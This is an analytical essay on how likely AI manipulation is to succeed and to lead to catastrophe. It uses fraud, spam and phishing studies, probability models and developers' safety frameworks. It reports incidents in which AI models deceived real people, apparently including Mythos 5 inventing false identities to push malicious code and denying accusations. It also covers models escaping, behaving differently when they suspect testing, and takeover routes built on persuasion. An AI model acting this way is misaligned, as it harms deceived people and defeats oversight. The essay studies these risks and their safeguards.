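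A manipulator might care most about how much people disclosed. People's comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the AI, so even a cold AI can learn a lot about its users. Those who discussed personal matters also came to rely on the AI more than those who discussed politics. On a measure of reliance that included acting on the AI's advice, they scored 7 points higher in the first week and 10 points higher by the fourth.

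The participants had agreed to talk with the AI every weekday, so the experiment can't show how many would have kept returning by choice. Kirk and colleagues also didn't test whether attached users were easier to manipulate. But some people do return by choice. In a survey before the experiment, 8% of the participants said they used AI for companionship or emotional support every week, and 4% said they did so every day. These groups are too small to swing most elections, but a fraudster looking for lonely people would find many potential victims in them.

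### One chosen target

Most of the evidence about elections and surveys concerns averages over large groups. Someone who wants a password needs only one person to give it up, so they face different obstacles.

Getting people's attention is often much easier when their work requires them to give it. A voter can ignore a text from a campaign, but a recruiter has to read job applications and an accounts clerk has to open invoices. AISI cites reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies, which presumably had invited strangers to apply. An AI system that works as somebody's assistant has their attention all day. Unlike the chatbot with hidden views on basic income, it may only need to raise subjects that are part of the job. These people therefore get little of the protection that inattention gives the public against mass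 persuasion.

Vigilance protects some targets better than others. A manipulator who can choose will look for people who are inexperienced, isolated or in a hurry, and an average over thousands of participants is a poor guide to how they will respond. But people with access to something valuable may have had security training and be unusually suspicious.

Vigilance also requires something to check a claim against. In the online discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, one contributor worries that an AI could influence a decision-maker's close allies, constituents and social media feed as well as the decision-maker. The decision-maker might then check a claim with three people and get the same false answer from each. But an AI that could arrange this would already be very powerful, and the scenario doesn't explain how a system that can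 only exchange text with one person would gain that power.

The doubt about acts applies strongly to a chosen target who understands the request. An employee who gives away a login can lose their job, whereas signing a petition takes only a minute. Deception can remove that protection by hiding the risk, for example by making the employee think they are helping a colleague. Intelligence could help here, because the manipulator has to invent a story that makes the harmful act look routine and keep it consistent when the employee asks questions.

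A low chance of success matters more to a manipulator with a single target than to a campaign or a fraud gang, which can approach thousands of people and wait for the few who respond. A manipulator who needs one particular engineer gets only a handful of tries, and each clumsy one may make her more suspicious. The manipulator can move on after a failure if any engineer at any of a hundred companies will do.

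## How a low chance per attempt adds up

A fraudster who can keep trying new engineers may fail with almost all of them and still get a login. The chance of getting one depends on how many attempts the fraudster gets and how each failure affects the next attempt.

### Independent attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. Each fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

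1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and the fraudster makes 1,000 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. It is below 100%, even though 1,000 attempts bring one success on average, because some fraudsters would get two or three logins and others would get none. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000 attempts.

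With few attempts, the chance of at least one success is close to *n* times *p*. Ten attempts give a 1% chance and 100 attempts give 9.5%. If *p* were one in a million, even 1,000 attempts would give only 0.1%. To judge the overall chance, we therefore need to know both how rare success is and how many attempts the manipulator can make.

The overall chance of success changes little if some engineers are more gullible than others. Suppose 990 of them would never give up a login, and the other ten would each do so 10% of the time. The average is still 1 in 1,000, and the chance of at least one success is 65%. The fraudster doesn't have to know who the ten are, as long as approaching everyone is practical.

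### When every attempt has the same flaw

Now suppose the fraudster tells all 1,000 engineers the same story about an urgent software update. If real updates never arrive that way, every engineer may see through the story for the same reason.

Say there is a 10% chance that the story is believable, and that each engineer falls for a believable story 1% of the time. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 1,000. But the chance of getting at least one login from 1,000 attempts is now only 10%, and making 10,000 attempts wouldn't raise it. The average number of victims per 1,000 attempts is still one, because there is a 10% chance of about ten victims. A gang that runs many such frauds for money may not mind, but someone who needs a single login is much worse off.

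The fraudster can do better by varying the story. Ten different stories, each told to 100 engineers, give a 48% chance of success if the stories don't share a flaw. Intelligence could help the fraudster invent such stories. Researchers suspect that heavy post-training makes an AI model's replies more alike, so a single model might be worse at this than a group of people.

Uncertainty about *p* has the same effect as a shared flaw. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that the success rate is 1% and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average estimate is 1 in 1,000, and putting that into the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, when the correct figure is 10%.

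### Getting caught

A failed attempt can also put an end to the fraud, for example if an engineer reports it. Suppose each failure has a chance *d* of being the one that gets the fraudster caught. Each attempt then has three possible results:

1. It succeeds, with probability *p*.
2. It fails and the fraudster gets caught, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*.
3. It fails and nobody notices, so the fraudster tries again with the same chances as before.

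The fraud ends only in success or in getting caught, so the total chance of success is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If *p* is 0.001 and *d* is 0.01, this comes to about 9%. Although there is no fixed limit on the number of attempts, the fraudster will typically make only about 90 before the attempts end.

Doubling *p* to 0.002 nearly doubles the chance that the fraud eventually works, from 9% to about 17%. Yet such a small gain in skill would be very hard to measure. Researchers would need about 23,500 attempts by each of two manipulators to have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000. A modest improvement matters most when success is rare. If *p* were already 10%, doubling it would only raise the total chance from 92% to 96%.

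Halving *d* helps a manipulator as much as doubling *p*. They could lower *d* by making requests that seem innocent when they fail, so that an engineer says no and forgets about it. Greater intelligence might help more with this than with changing anyone's mind. Defenders can raise *d*. If one failure in ten got the fraudster caught, instead of one in a hundred, the fraudster's total chance of success would fall from 9% to about 1%.

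However, the formula assumes that the fraudster makes one attempt at a time. If all 1,000 messages go out in the same minute, nobody can report the first before the last arrives, and the chance of success goes back up to 63%. Software can easily contact 1,000 people in a minute, which one person with a telephone cannot do.

### When one person is not enough

Some schemes need several people. Suppose an AI system needs three accomplices and can approach 1,000 people, each of whom agrees with probability 0.001. There is about a 37% chance that nobody agrees, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and an 18% chance that exactly two do. That leaves an 8% chance of finding at least three.

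Skill makes a bigger difference here. Doubling *p* raises the chance from 8% to 32%:

| Situation | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent approaches, one person needed | 63% | 86% |
| 1,000 independent approaches, three people needed | 8% | 32% |
| Approaches until caught (*d* = 0.01), one person needed | 9% | 17% |
| Approaches until caught (*d* = 0.01), three people needed | 0.08% | 0.5% |

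In the last row, doubling *p* makes success about six times as likely, though still very unlikely. Even these figures are too high, because they assume that nobody who agrees later changes their mind or tells a friend, and that any three people will do. If the scheme needs three particular people and gets one try with each, the chance is one in a billion.

### When is it worth trying?

Whether anyone would try at such odds depends on what they stand to gain and lose. If success brings a gain *G* and failure a loss *L*, an attempt pays on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

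*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

A trick that hardly ever works can still be worth trying if little is lost when it fails. Suppose a clerk could make £5,000 by tricking a colleague, but would lose a job worth £95,000 to him if the trick failed. The trick pays only if he is more than 95% sure it will work. A fraudster in another country who tries the same trick for the same £5,000 might lose only £1 worth of time, so it pays if the chance of success is better than about 1 in 5,000.

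It is less clear what an AI system stands to lose. Its developer might retrain or withdraw it, but the system loses something only if this would frustrate its aims. The formula also leaves out scruples, which are why most people who could profit from cheating a colleague never work out the odds.

### What spammers earn

Spam costs almost nothing to send. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, to measure how often spam works. They changed the links in some of Storm's emails to point to harmless copies of the spammers' websites.

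Over 26 days, Storm's computers sent almost 350 million of these emails to advertise an online pharmacy. Roughly one email in 33,000 brought a visitor to the site. Of those visitors, 28 tried to buy something, which is about one attempted purchase for every 12 million emails. At that rate, 1,000 emails would have a 0.008% chance of producing an attempted purchase. Most spam never reaches a reader, though, so the chance of persuading someone who saw the email was higher.

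Other emails invited people to download what looked like a program for viewing electronic postcards. About one email in 226,000 led somebody to run it. This success rate was more than 50 times that of the pharmacy emails, perhaps because the program was free and people didn't know what they were agreeing to.

The pharmacy emails earned about $2,700. Kanich and colleagues had access to only about 1.5% of the Storm network, so they estimated that all of its pharmacy spam brought in around $7,000 a day.

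Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million emails. A typical order was worth about $100, and a spammer working on commission might keep half, so they would need about one sale per 625,000 emails to break even. The real rate was one-twentieth of that. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were selling the pills themselves, since they could send emails for almost nothing.

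Getting caught didn't stop them either. About 81% of the hijacked computers that reported back on their deliveries appeared on a blacklist that email providers use to block spam. Those that weren't already on it but were added later were typically added within an hour and a half. But Storm had many other computers and carried on. The formula for the chance of getting caught fits a manipulator with something to lose, such as a reputation or their only account, much better than one who can replace whatever gets blocked.

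### Why scammers put people off

A message that persuades more people can earn less money. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) examines why scammers still send emails offering a share of a Nigerian fortune, when these emails are so notorious that most people recognise them at once and the senders could easily name a different country.

Herley's explanation is that sending the emails is nearly free, but answering the replies isn't. The scammer may have to write to each person for weeks, and those who get suspicious before paying have wasted the scammer's time. An absurd story puts these people off at the start. Some invented figures show how this could work:

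| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who end up paying £2,000 | 10 | 6 |
| Money received | £20,000 | £12,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs £25 to pursue | −£5,000 | £9,500 |
| Profit if each reply costs 10p to pursue | £19,900 | £11,990 |

When a human writes the replies, the absurd email makes a profit despite getting four fewer victims than the plausible one, which loses money. Herley also shows that scammers can profitably pursue a much smaller share of potential victims when those victims are rarer.

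*Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, on the website Cognition and Culture, objects that Herley has no data on success rates. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails because the format is cheap and once worked well, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the money. In that case, the emails would be common without being a clever way to choose victims.

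If Herley is right, AI could change what scammers do even if it were no more persuasive than they are. In the last row of the table, where pursuing a reply costs almost nothing, the plausible email is more profitable. Scammers who no longer have to ration their time could go after fairly careful people, whom they used to deter deliberately.

### AI-written phishing

Phishing emails imitate a trustworthy sender to get people to click a link or give up a password. Spear phishing tailors the email to its recipient, which used to take a person's time. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested an AI tool that researches people and writes to them automatically. They compared four kinds of email on 101 participants:

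| Email | People who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The tie between AI and the experts is much less certain than it looks. If the groups were about the same size, each had only about 25 people, and the true figure for AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%.

A much larger trial found lower rates, with a human clearly outperforming AI. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested emails on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. About 10% of people clicked the link in a personalised email written by AI, compared with about 4% for generic emails. A phishing researcher who spent seven minutes on each personalised email got 24% of people to click. The researcher's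 result comes from only 99 emails, but the lead over AI is too large to be chance.

These models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the university had warned its staff that test emails were coming. More capable models would probably do better, as would any model writing to people who hadn't been warned. On the other hand, the researchers made sure the spam filter let every email through. That may not have mattered much, because the filter caught only 1 of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

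Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but they compared different kinds of people. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none. The researchers also sent the generic AI email to 300 people who did have information online, and about 7% of them clicked. Personalisation raised clicks by about half compared with that group. This figure is rough because the group was small, but it is closer to the modest benefits that most studies of personalised political messages have found.

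More information about a person didn't help the AI either. More than 12% of the people with little or moderate information online clicked on its emails, but only about 6% of those with the most did. Czybik and colleagues found that the models made less direct use of the facts when they had many. People with a large public profile may also be warier, since they were slightly less likely to click on the generic emails too.

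These differences hardly matter to someone who needs only one click. Nine emails by the human expert would give roughly a 90% chance of at least one click, as would 22 personalised AI emails or about 55 generic ones. The 22 AI emails would cost less than a dollar in total, at around $0.03 each, while the expert's nine would take an hour of work.

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out that clicking a link is often not enough to compromise a computer, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. Suppose that 1 click in 100 leads to a working login. With a click rate of 10%, each email then succeeds 1 time in 1,000. Sending 1,000 emails would cost about $30 and give the same 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

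The attempts probably wouldn't be independent. Czybik and colleagues note that their emails reused the same sender names, which the university could have blocked once it noticed the pattern, so one alert employee could protect all the others. Security after the click, such as a login that also needs a code from the employee's phone, could make many attempts fail for a shared reason.

Even so, an attacker targeting an organisation with thousands of employees needs only one attempt to work. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and to limit what an intruder can do with them.

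### AISI's incident of July 2026

In spam and phishing, a person decides whether to try. In the incident at AISI, an AI system made that choice. AISI was testing seven models on a cyber security challenge, with access to the internet and with the developers' filters against misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at deceiving real people. These actions came from 10 of the 122 runs:

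| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project, who refused to accept its malicious code. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The 19 actions shouldn't be counted as 19 separate failures of AI manipulation, because AISI describes them as clustered and most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. If that effort counts as a single attempt, its failure is compatible with almost any success rate. Some of the 19 also targeted other AI systems rather than people. Even if all 19 had been independent attempts, failing every time would be quite likely with a success rate of 5% and plausible with one as high as 15%.

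The attempts may also have helped one another. One agent left behind accounts and instructions, which agents in later runs found and used. When later attempts can build on earlier ones, the chance of success can be higher than the formula for independent attempts gives. The link between attempts had the opposite effect in the example of the fraudster's bad story, where it made success less likely.

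AISI judged that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that people's vigilance stopped them rather than a technical barrier. In one case, a member of the public who suspected the code ran it in an isolated environment set up for that purpose. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). A less careful person might have run the code on an ordinary computer.

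The same person warned publicly that the code was malicious, but the agent kept going. It denied the accusation and used a second false identity to back up the denial. The main effort lasted about 34 hours. The people the agent tried to deceive could refuse it and warn others, but they couldn't switch it off. AISI stopped it after an alert about unusual network traffic, shutting down every run within an hour.

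AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this was the common failure in several recent incidents at different organisations. Better monitoring would raise *d* without making anyone harder to deceive.

AISI later studied how often models would make such an attempt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated cyber security challenges in which they could attack outsiders who had nothing to do with the task. They counted how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code:

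| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Someone weighing the odds would behave in roughly the same way, which suggests that these models would try more often if it were easier. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which should restrain them even when the odds are good.

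Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the practical obstacles may partly explain why Mythos 5 tried more often than Opus 4.8, and why each newer OpenAI model tried more often than the one before it. A more capable model can get past more of these obstacles. Greater intelligence may therefore increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each one works. It doesn't necessarily lead to more attempts, though, since Anthropic's later models hardly ever tried.

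Those later models also suspected more often that someone was testing their behaviour, so they might be less restrained outside tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model may have attacked thinking that nobody real was involved. In 89% of its runs, it reasoned that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Mythos 5 is harder to excuse. In reconstructions of the original incident, the researchers added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but when left to carry on with the task, it attacked just as often as before. Even when explicitly told not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

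## How much weight a small chance of catastrophe deserves

Most attempts at manipulation fail, as the one at AISI did. The argument's fourth premise is that the risk can still be severe if the harm is large enough. A 1 in 2,000 chance of losing £100 costs you 5p on average, which is hardly worth thinking about. A 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people amounts to 50 expected deaths, and most governments would pay a lot to prevent it.

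### An illustrative estimate

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system attempts a campaign of manipulation, a 9% chance that the campaign succeeds, and a 5% chance that success leads to a catastrophe. The overall chance is

0.10 × 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.00045,

or about 1 in 2,200. These numbers are only for illustration. The 9% is the earlier result for a fraudster who keeps trying until caught, and the other two are invented.

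Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, so the one we know least about matters most. The table changes one number at a time and holds the other two fixed.

| Factor | Low value | Overall chance | High value | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system attempts a campaign | 1% | 1 in 22,000 | 60% | 1 in 370 |
| The campaign succeeds | 1% | 1 in 20,000 | 63% | 1 in 320 |
| Success leads to catastrophe | 0.01% | 1 in 1.1 million | 50% | 1 in 220 |

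The 60% is how often Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's simulations. The values for success are the fraudster's chances when he is caught more easily and when he contacts 1,000 people at once. We have nothing comparable to constrain the last factor, which is what happens after the manipulation works. Two people could agree completely about psychology and still disagree about the risk by a factor of 5,000 because they differ on that factor.

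The three factors may also rise and fall together. Suppose future systems are equally likely to be weak or strong, and the three chances are 2%, 1% and 1% for a weak system and 18%, 17% and 9% for a strong one. The averages are still 10%, 9% and 5%, but the average overall chance is about 1 in 730, three times as high as before, and nearly all of it comes from the strong systems.

Greater intelligence contributes only part of the risk. If it doubled the fraudster's chance per attempt, the overall chance would rise from 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 1,200, so more than half of the resulting risk would exist without it.

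In its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people has a chance of over 1 in 5,000 per year. The risk in the AI example is more than twice that limit if it covers one year of a system's use, but within the limit if it covers ten, since the annual risk is then about 1 in 22,000. But a catastrophe could kill far more than 50 people. If the limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 5,000 would have to be rarer than 1 in 500,000 per year, and the AI system would exceed that limit whether the example covers one year or ten.

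Many people who worry about AI would find 1 in 2,200 much too low. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as calling a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number". The example's figure is less than 1/200 of Hinton's. Anyone who accepted both figures would have to think that nearly all the danger came from other systems or from something other than manipulation.

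### From one deceived person to a catastrophe

People often assume the link between successful manipulation and catastrophe without arguing for it. One deceived person can do a lot of damage. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on catastrophic risks published in May 2026, gives two levels of severe harm, $1 billion in damage and more than 50 deaths. It would take forty frauds the size of Arup's to reach $1 billion.

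Deceiving one person can give an attacker more access when many others rely on what that person approves. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a free compression program included in many Linux systems. Other accounts, probably false identities, pressed the overstretched maintainer to share control, and eventually he did. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden back door that could have opened a vast number of servers to attack. Before it reached most of them, the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the cause. The manipulation had worked, but the plan failed at a later step that didn't involve persuasion.

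Some organisations also make sure that no one can do anything very dangerous alone. A single officer can't launch an American land-based nuclear missile, and many companies require two people to approve a large payment or a change to important software. A manipulator then has to deceive both people, and the second may question a request that the first accepted.

An AI system trying to take control of a country would face even more steps. It would have to keep its access without anyone noticing, and turn that access into money, computers or weapons. It would also have to find people or machines to act for it, and withstand governments once they realised what was happening. The 5% in the example means about a 47% chance of success at each of these four steps. At 30% each, the chance of completing all four is below 1%.

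Splitting a plan into steps can make it look harder than it is, though. A system that fails at one step may find another route, and success at one step, such as getting money, may make the next easier. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a scenario in which an AI system combines persuasion, social engineering and long-term planning. TakeoverBench claims only that such takeovers become possible once AI systems have the necessary capabilities, and this claim is little help in estimating how probable they are.

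### Is manipulation central to AI takeover?

Linch thinks persuasion is among the most important AI capabilities to worry about, but that many people in AI safety treat it as just one of many things to track. One reason to expect persuasion to matter in the earliest routes to takeover is that an early system may have no robots, weapons or legal authority of its own, but could persuade humans to use theirs.

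*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system's persuasion needn't be far above the human level to cause a catastrophe, because the system could recruit people as proxies. The essay cites religions as evidence that people can be gathered around a cause. It concedes that adults are hard to convert, and that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and adoption, but argues that AI has advantages over human cult leaders because "a god that actually responds to prayers" is much easier to sell. Even so, births and conquests take time. Several AI companies are now within months of one another, so a system that needed years to build a following would face rivals as capable as itself.

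Persuasion could work faster where people's choices depend on what they expect of each other. Suppose ten generals would each join a coup only if they expected at least five of the others to join. If they all expect nobody to join, nobody does. If an AI system convinces each general that the others have already agreed, all ten join, although none has changed his mind about the government. The system only has to create ten false beliefs, but the plan could fail if any general phones another to check.

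The rival view is that an AI system able to take over would have better ways to do it than talking. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI decided in September 2026 that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A system that can break in by itself has less need to trick an engineer into handing over a login. But hacking and manipulation also help each other. For example, a hacker who can read a company's emails will know whom to deceive and what they expect to hear.

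Research on how people might seize power with AI also gives other capabilities a large role. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines three sources of danger: AI workers loyal only to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to powerful AI. It also considers coups that use military AI, where a leader whose weapons obey automatically doesn't have to persuade soldiers to fire.

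nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a chance of about 23% that a group of under 25 people will gain control of humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of the 23% involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These estimates concern people using obedient AI, so they don't tell us how likely an AI system is to take over by itself. But a disobedient system would face the same governments, and would usually start with less power than the head of a large company.

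Safeguards could matter more than any of these capabilities. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The main effort to deceive people at AISI lasted about 34 hours, so such an alert would have come very early. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. If developers monitor only the models they already consider dangerous, they may miss models whose abilities they have underestimated.

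### Tiny probabilities of huge harms

Some critics distrust multiplying probabilities by harms. Bostrom illustrated the problem in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), in which a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return a larger sum the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until even a minute chance that he is telling the truth makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Anyone who always follows expected value can be robbed this way, and someone raising money for AI safety could in principle use the same trick.

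One solution is to ignore very small probabilities. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended treating a probability as zero once it is low enough, and put his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed a much higher threshold of 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk such a man ignores. The 1 in 2,200 chance in the example is too large to ignore by either standard.

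Thresholds are hard to apply because people can divide a risk into smaller ones. If the 1 in 2,200 is spread evenly over a year, the risk on any single day is about 1 in 800,000. Somebody who applied Buffon's threshold each morning would ignore the risk every day, yet over the year would run a risk that he considers worth attention. The threshold has to apply to the whole course of action, but it isn't obvious where one ends and the next begins.

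Hayden Wilkinson goes further in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022). Fanaticism is the view that however good a guaranteed benefit is, a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one is better. Part of his case can be put as a series of trades. If you would trade the certainty of saving one life for a 99% chance of saving a thousand, you might then trade that for a 98.01% chance of saving a million, and so on, with each trade multiplying the chance by 0.99. After about 3,500 trades, your chance of saving anyone has fallen to Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion. To avoid this result, you must either refuse a trade that lowers the chance of success only slightly and multiplies the benefit by as much as anyone likes, or deny that a series of improvements must leave you better off. Most people find the second option just as hard to accept.

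The argument about AI doesn't depend on Wilkinson being right. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive today, about 8 billion people, a 1 in 2,200 chance of it would amount to roughly 3.6 million expected deaths, which is ample reason to act even without assuming astronomical stakes.

The argument becomes more like Pascal's mugging when people count the trillions who might live in the future. With enough future people, the 5% in the example could fall to one in a billion and the expected harm would still be enormous, so evidence that manipulation rarely leads to catastrophe would make no difference to the conclusion. Anyone using the argument can check for this problem by asking whether a much lower probability would change what they recommend.

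The objection is also stronger against some individual decisions. If one safety project would reduce the total risk by a thousandth, the chance that it prevents a catastrophe is about 1 in 2.2 million. That is far above Monton's threshold but far below Buffon's. But most of us don't think people are fanatical for voting, even though one vote has a very small chance of deciding a national election.

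### When the inputs are guesses

An estimate based on three guesses can't be more reliable than the guesses. nonplus admits this about the 23%, which combines gut estimates with a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cyber security, so the chance that a campaign succeeds may be harder to estimate than the chance that a hack does.

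Sceptics sometimes conclude that we should ignore such risks until someone measures them. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a reason not to in "Probing the Improbable" (2010), which dealt with fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. A calculation that a disaster is extremely unlikely may itself be mistaken. The real chance is therefore

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

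Suppose an expert argues that manipulation has only a 1 in a million chance of leading to catastrophe. Say the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times the expert's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A second argument that didn't share the first one's weaknesses would therefore reduce the overall chance much more than lowering the expert's figure would.

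Allowing for error in a middling estimate such as 1 in 2,200 can raise or lower the overall chance. If there is a 10% chance that the estimate is badly wrong and the real risk is zero, the overall chance falls only to about 1 in 2,500. If the real risk in that case is 1 in 100, it rises to about 1 in 700. The possible increase is therefore larger than the possible decrease, but only if 1 in 100 is a reasonable figure for the case in which the estimate is wrong. The formula can't settle whether it is, and without an independent reason to choose that figure, the same reasoning could make almost any fear look serious, including fears about mobile phone masts or cursed tombs.

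### What precaution costs

Precautions against manipulation use resources, which should be weighed against the risk. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, and that the company requires it whenever it trains models at least as capable as Sol with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

Making AI less persuasive would also lose some benefits. Conversations with GPT-4 weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and Claude raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Binder compares a persuader to a financial market maker, who takes a cut but helps both buyers and sellers make trades they want. If an AI persuades people by finding deals that are good for them, making it less persuasive would prevent some of those deals.

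The benefits of a persuasive AI system could sometimes outweigh the risk of catastrophe. Suppose 10 million smokers talk to such a system and it persuades 1 in 1,000 of them to quit. If quitting spares a quarter of those 10,000 people an early death, the system saves 2,500 lives. If the system also carries a 1 in 2,200 chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people, that risk amounts to about 450 expected deaths. On these invented numbers, switching the system off would lead to more expected deaths than leaving it on. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the risk rises to about 45,000 expected deaths, and switching the system off would lead to fewer.

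Developers rarely face such a stark choice, though. A smoker can still get good advice from a system whose developer monitors it for fraud, and a company that requires two people to approve each software change loses only some time. Precautions like these reduce the chance that one deceived person leads to disaster, without limiting useful persuasion. They are worth taking even if manipulation is a minor risk, because they also stop human fraudsters.

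### How AI developers have weighed the risk

OpenAI at first treated persuasion as a major danger. It uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the first version, from December 2023, persuasion was one of four kinds of risk that OpenAI tracked and graded from low to critical. The others were cyber security, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

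OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced them to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. It would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some people criticized the removal in particular, while others praised the new version's clearer categories.

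Under the 2025 version of its risk framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger meets all five criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists them as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. In an expected-harm test, a very large harm can make up for a low probability, but OpenAI's framework excludes a risk that fails any one criterion, however large it is. Manipulation is hard to measure and often works slowly, so it could be excluded for either reason even if the risk is not small.

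OpenAI was still using the 2025 version in September 2026, when it applied it to Astra. By then it had said that it was rewriting the framework, but Astra's hacking ability and the break-in at Hugging Face had prompted that decision, not persuasion.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers harmful manipulation alongside cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. For the other three, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and sets out three tiers of capability. It does neither for manipulation, and describes its approach there as "exploratory". It argues that monitoring models after release addresses risks such as influence operations better than testing them beforehand.

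That makes sense for influence operations, which need an audience and leave traces investigators can find. It would do nothing about a model that deceives people before release. Both the AISI incident and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing. OpenAI's separate category for loss of control partly fills this gap, because its tiers depend partly on a model's ability to deceive and to act without authorisation.

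In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The company said it had developed new tests for this danger that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Akbulut and colleagues later used that approach in an experiment on more than 10,000 people.

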